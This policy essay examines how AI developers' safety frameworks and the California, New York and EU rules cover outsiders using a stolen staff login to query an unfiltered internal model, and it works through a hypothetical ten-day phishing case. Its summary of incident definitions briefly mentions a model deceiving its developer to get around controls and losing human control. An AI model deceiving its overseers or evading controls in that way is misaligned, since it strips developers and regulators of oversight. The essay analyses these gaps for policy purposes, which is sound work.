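Anthropic's reason for excluding some insiders has also weakened. A single stolen login gives one person or group access to a model without safeguards, which adds little risk if the danger comes from thousands of novices. By 2026, the company was also concerned about what one expert team could do with Mythos 5, and such a team may need only one login.

### The version in force since July 2026

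Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which appears to be the latest version, took effect on 8 July. For each dangerous capability, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do and another lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the industry column unilaterally.

For known types of chemical and biological weapons, the industry column calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". A product surface is an interface that Anthropic offers to users, such as its chat app. A helpful-only model on an internal server isn't a product surface, and a thief who queries it doesn't steal its weights. Read literally, the recommendation doesn't cover either route into an internal model.

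For new types of weapons, the recommended protections should also prevent catastrophic harm through "unauthorized access to or modification of models", with stolen weights as one example. This recommendation covers an outsider using a researcher's login, because that access is unauthorised. Meeting it would require roughly RAND's SL4, depending on who the strongest plausible attackers are.

The most relevant recommendation is that even malicious employees with the highest level of access should be unable to cause a catastrophe using models that could automate much of AI research. Developers should also account for internal tools that are "less restricted than product surfaces". Anthropic expects this to require a usage policy for staff, backed by controls that even the chief executive couldn't bypass. Controls that stopped an insider with every permission would very likely also stop an outsider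 whose stolen credentials carried only some of those permissions.

All three passages are in the industry column. In its own column, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and includes its "eyes on everything" plan. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi welcomes the recommendation on insiders but calls the February version, which introduced the two columns, "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

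In two situations, Anthropic does promise to delay development if it falls short. Both concern models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it would require a strong safety argument along the lines of the industry column. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it would match or exceed their protections.

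The policy also requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all publicly deployed models, but an internal model only if it adds significantly to the risks from misaligned AI or automated research. A new internal model that was much better at hacking or biology might not qualify on those grounds alone. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic went further and considered all its models, including those it runs only internally. It assessed a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals, but did so in the chapter on sabotage by the model itself.

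### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against inside and outside attackers. These safeguards aren't limited to model weights, so they cover an outsider with a stolen login.

Google DeepMind's framework ties its security levels to exfiltration, the copying of weights out of the company's control, so the levels don't directly apply to someone who uses stolen credentials only to send requests to a model. Its measures for internal use don't cover this case either, because they concern models that might undermine human control.

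Either company may still protect its staff logins well. A framework covers the risks a company has chosen to make public promises about. Ordinary security policies probably cover much of the rest, but companies rarely publish them.

### What the laws ask about internal use

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act became law that December and takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs agrees to follow the code's measures.

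Kwon and Casper compared what the three, as they stood in January 2026, require when a company uses a model only internally. The two state laws are nearly identical on this point. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, they must send regulators a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

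Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the volume of requests or how much the company relies on the answers. A helpful-only model that 40 testers use a few days each quarter might not qualify, even though it could be the company's most dangerous model.

SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models against unauthorised modification or transfer. It has no equivalent requirement for the logins that can query those models, so a company could comply without describing how it protects those logins.

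The EU's AI Act may reach further, because it counts a system as put into service even if a company supplies it only for its own use. Kwon and Casper, who draw on a legal analysis by Pistillo, think that most internal models fall under the act once a company builds them into a working system with tools and permissions. The act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which Kwon and Casper take to include models built for safety experiments. These boundaries are untested, but a developer might claim the exemption for a helpful-only model that it uses only in safety tests. The claim would be much weaker if the model also helped engineers build products.

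Companies that sign the Code must assess risks over a model's whole life, including before release. But they have to write a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. If a company keeps a model internal, European regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's procedures.

### What counts as a reportable incident

All three sets of rules require developers to report serious incidents, whether or not the model has been released.

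SB 53 calls these critical safety incidents and defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

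SB 53's clause on unauthorised access applies only if someone gains access to a model's weights and somebody is injured as a result. A lawyer might argue that anyone who queries a model is using its weights, but "access to the weights" more naturally means being able to read or copy them. The clause on catastrophic risk doesn't mention weights, but the law reserves "catastrophic risk" for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

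A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must note whether the incident involved internal use.

Under the EU Code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is injured. Stolen weights are the clearest example, but the term also covers cyberattacks connected with the model.

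### A stolen login used for ten days

Suppose a researcher at a large developer types her login into a fake page. For ten days, an outsider uses her account to question a helpful-only model. On the tenth day, a colleague notices requests that the researcher doesn't remember making, and the company cancels the login within the hour. The weights never leave the servers, and nobody knows of any harm.

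| Rules | Closest provision | Report due | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights that causes death or injury | Day 25 | Almost certainly not |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Day 13 | Probably not, if New York defines the term as California does |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Day 15 | Arguably |
| Anthropic's version 3.4, if the company is Anthropic | Noteworthy deviation from described safeguards | The next Risk Report | Possibly |

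In California, the company would probably have no duty to report the theft, because the intruder had no access to the weights, nobody was hurt, and the model followed its user's instructions and did not deceive its developer. The company could mention the theft in its next quarterly summary, but the law only requires that summary to cover risk assessments.

If one of the answers helped someone injure a single person, the clause on unauthorised access still wouldn't apply, because it covers only weights. The clause on catastrophic risk would apply if the answers helped to kill a hundred people, but California would learn of the stolen login after the catastrophe that an earlier report might have helped to prevent.

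The EU Code is the most likely to require a report. Phishing an employee and using her session for ten days is a cyberattack in ordinary language. The company could reply that the breach wasn't serious, since it lost no weights and knows of no harm. A regulator could answer that the intruder had ten days with a model that refuses nothing, and that the company can't know what the intruder did with the answers. The outcome might depend on whether the logs showed harmless requests, such as for website code, or dangerous ones, such as how to grow a virus.

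Anthropic's policy requires Risk Reports to describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards deviated from its earlier descriptions. This can produce unusually frank disclosures, such as the August 2026 report's account of the contractors' missing classifiers. But a phished login may not count as a deviation if every safeguard worked as described and the attacker still got past them. A report's coverage can also end 30 days before publication. If the company discovered the theft just after that cutoff, the public might not read about it for about seven months.

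The legal deadlines run from the day the company discovers the theft, so the ten days of access don't make a report late. If the company never discovers the theft, no report is due. A developer with poor monitoring could therefore have fewer incidents to report than one that watches its accounts closely.

Staff can also alert the authorities. SB 53 protects employees who report concerns if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. A security engineer who investigated the stolen login might be covered, but the researcher it was stolen from probably wouldn't be. New York's law has no equivalent protection.

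### Proposals for wider rules

Kwon and Casper set out several ways to close the gaps without recommending any one of them. The most relevant would make a company's duties depend on what an internal system does, not on whether the company calls it research. Their possible triggers include doing work the company relies on, having access to sensitive infrastructure and operating with reduced safeguards. The last trigger would cover a helpful-only model from its first day, however few people used it. But a regulator would have to rely on the company to say which models had reduced safeguards.

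A numerical threshold, such as the total computing power a company has used to run a model internally, would be easier to verify and would limit how much the company could run the model before the rules applied. But it would work poorly against stolen credentials, because an intruder may need only a few hundred answers, and a rarely used helpful-only model could stay below the threshold for years.

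Kwon and Casper also consider requiring companies to keep records of model changes, capability tests and incidents, which regulators could inspect. Inspectors could then learn of a stolen login that the company had judged too minor to report. The quarterly summaries could include the underlying test data. Regulators have to accept the company's own description, since neither state law gives them an independent way to check it. Large developers must register with New York and renew every two years, so the state will know which companies to ask, but the register won't show what models they run internally.

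Penalties could include fines scaled to revenue, a ban on releasing new models until internal models comply, or personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent those models. Kwon and Casper think whistleblower protection is essential because these penalties only work if someone finds the violation.

A simpler change would be to count unauthorised use of a restricted model as an incident, even if no one was hurt. The ten-day case would then be reportable in every jurisdiction, but so would a contractor trying a newer model out of curiosity, and regulators could receive many trivial reports. Limiting the rule to models with reduced safeguards, or to models more capable than any on sale, would reduce the number.

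### Counting the people with access

Delaney and colleagues propose counting the employees and contractors who have access to less filtered versions of models. Regulators could then see, before any theft, how many logins would be useful to an attacker. If a company reported 40 people in one quarter and 900 in the next, a regulator could ask what had changed, even if nothing had gone wrong. Such a count might have revealed the roughly 50,000 workers on Anthropic's feedback platforms months before anyone noticed the missing classifiers, if the company had known to include them.

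The number of people with access is a crude measure of risk. Forty people with permanent access from any computer may be a greater risk than 200 who need approval each time and can connect only from an enrolled laptop. The count would be more informative alongside the rules for getting access and the average number of people who have it on a given day.

The main argument against publishing these numbers is that they would help attackers. An attacker who learns that 12 people in one team can use a helpful-only model can look for that team's members on professional networking sites and write to each of them. A list of access tiers by seniority would narrow the search further. Competitors would also learn how the company organises its research. The confidential annex that Delaney and colleagues want would avoid both problems.

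The argument is strongest for details that point to particular people. An attacker would learn little from a rounded total, such as "fewer than 100", since anyone can guess that a large developer has a few dozen testers. The total would still show outsiders whether a company restricts helpful-only access to a few specialists or gives it to most of its engineers. Publishing only the total would reconcile the public figures that Charnock and colleagues want with the confidential annex, since the regulator would still get the breakdown.

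Kwon and Casper note that companies worry confidential reports could leak through transparency laws or security breaches at the regulator. An agency that held access figures from every major developer would be an attractive target, and its staff can be phished too. Kwon and Casper think the problem is solvable because banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle comparable secrets, but it takes secure facilities and staff who understand the reports. A regulator could reduce the danger by asking for numbers without names, which would be enough to notice a sudden increase but would not tell a thief which employees to target.
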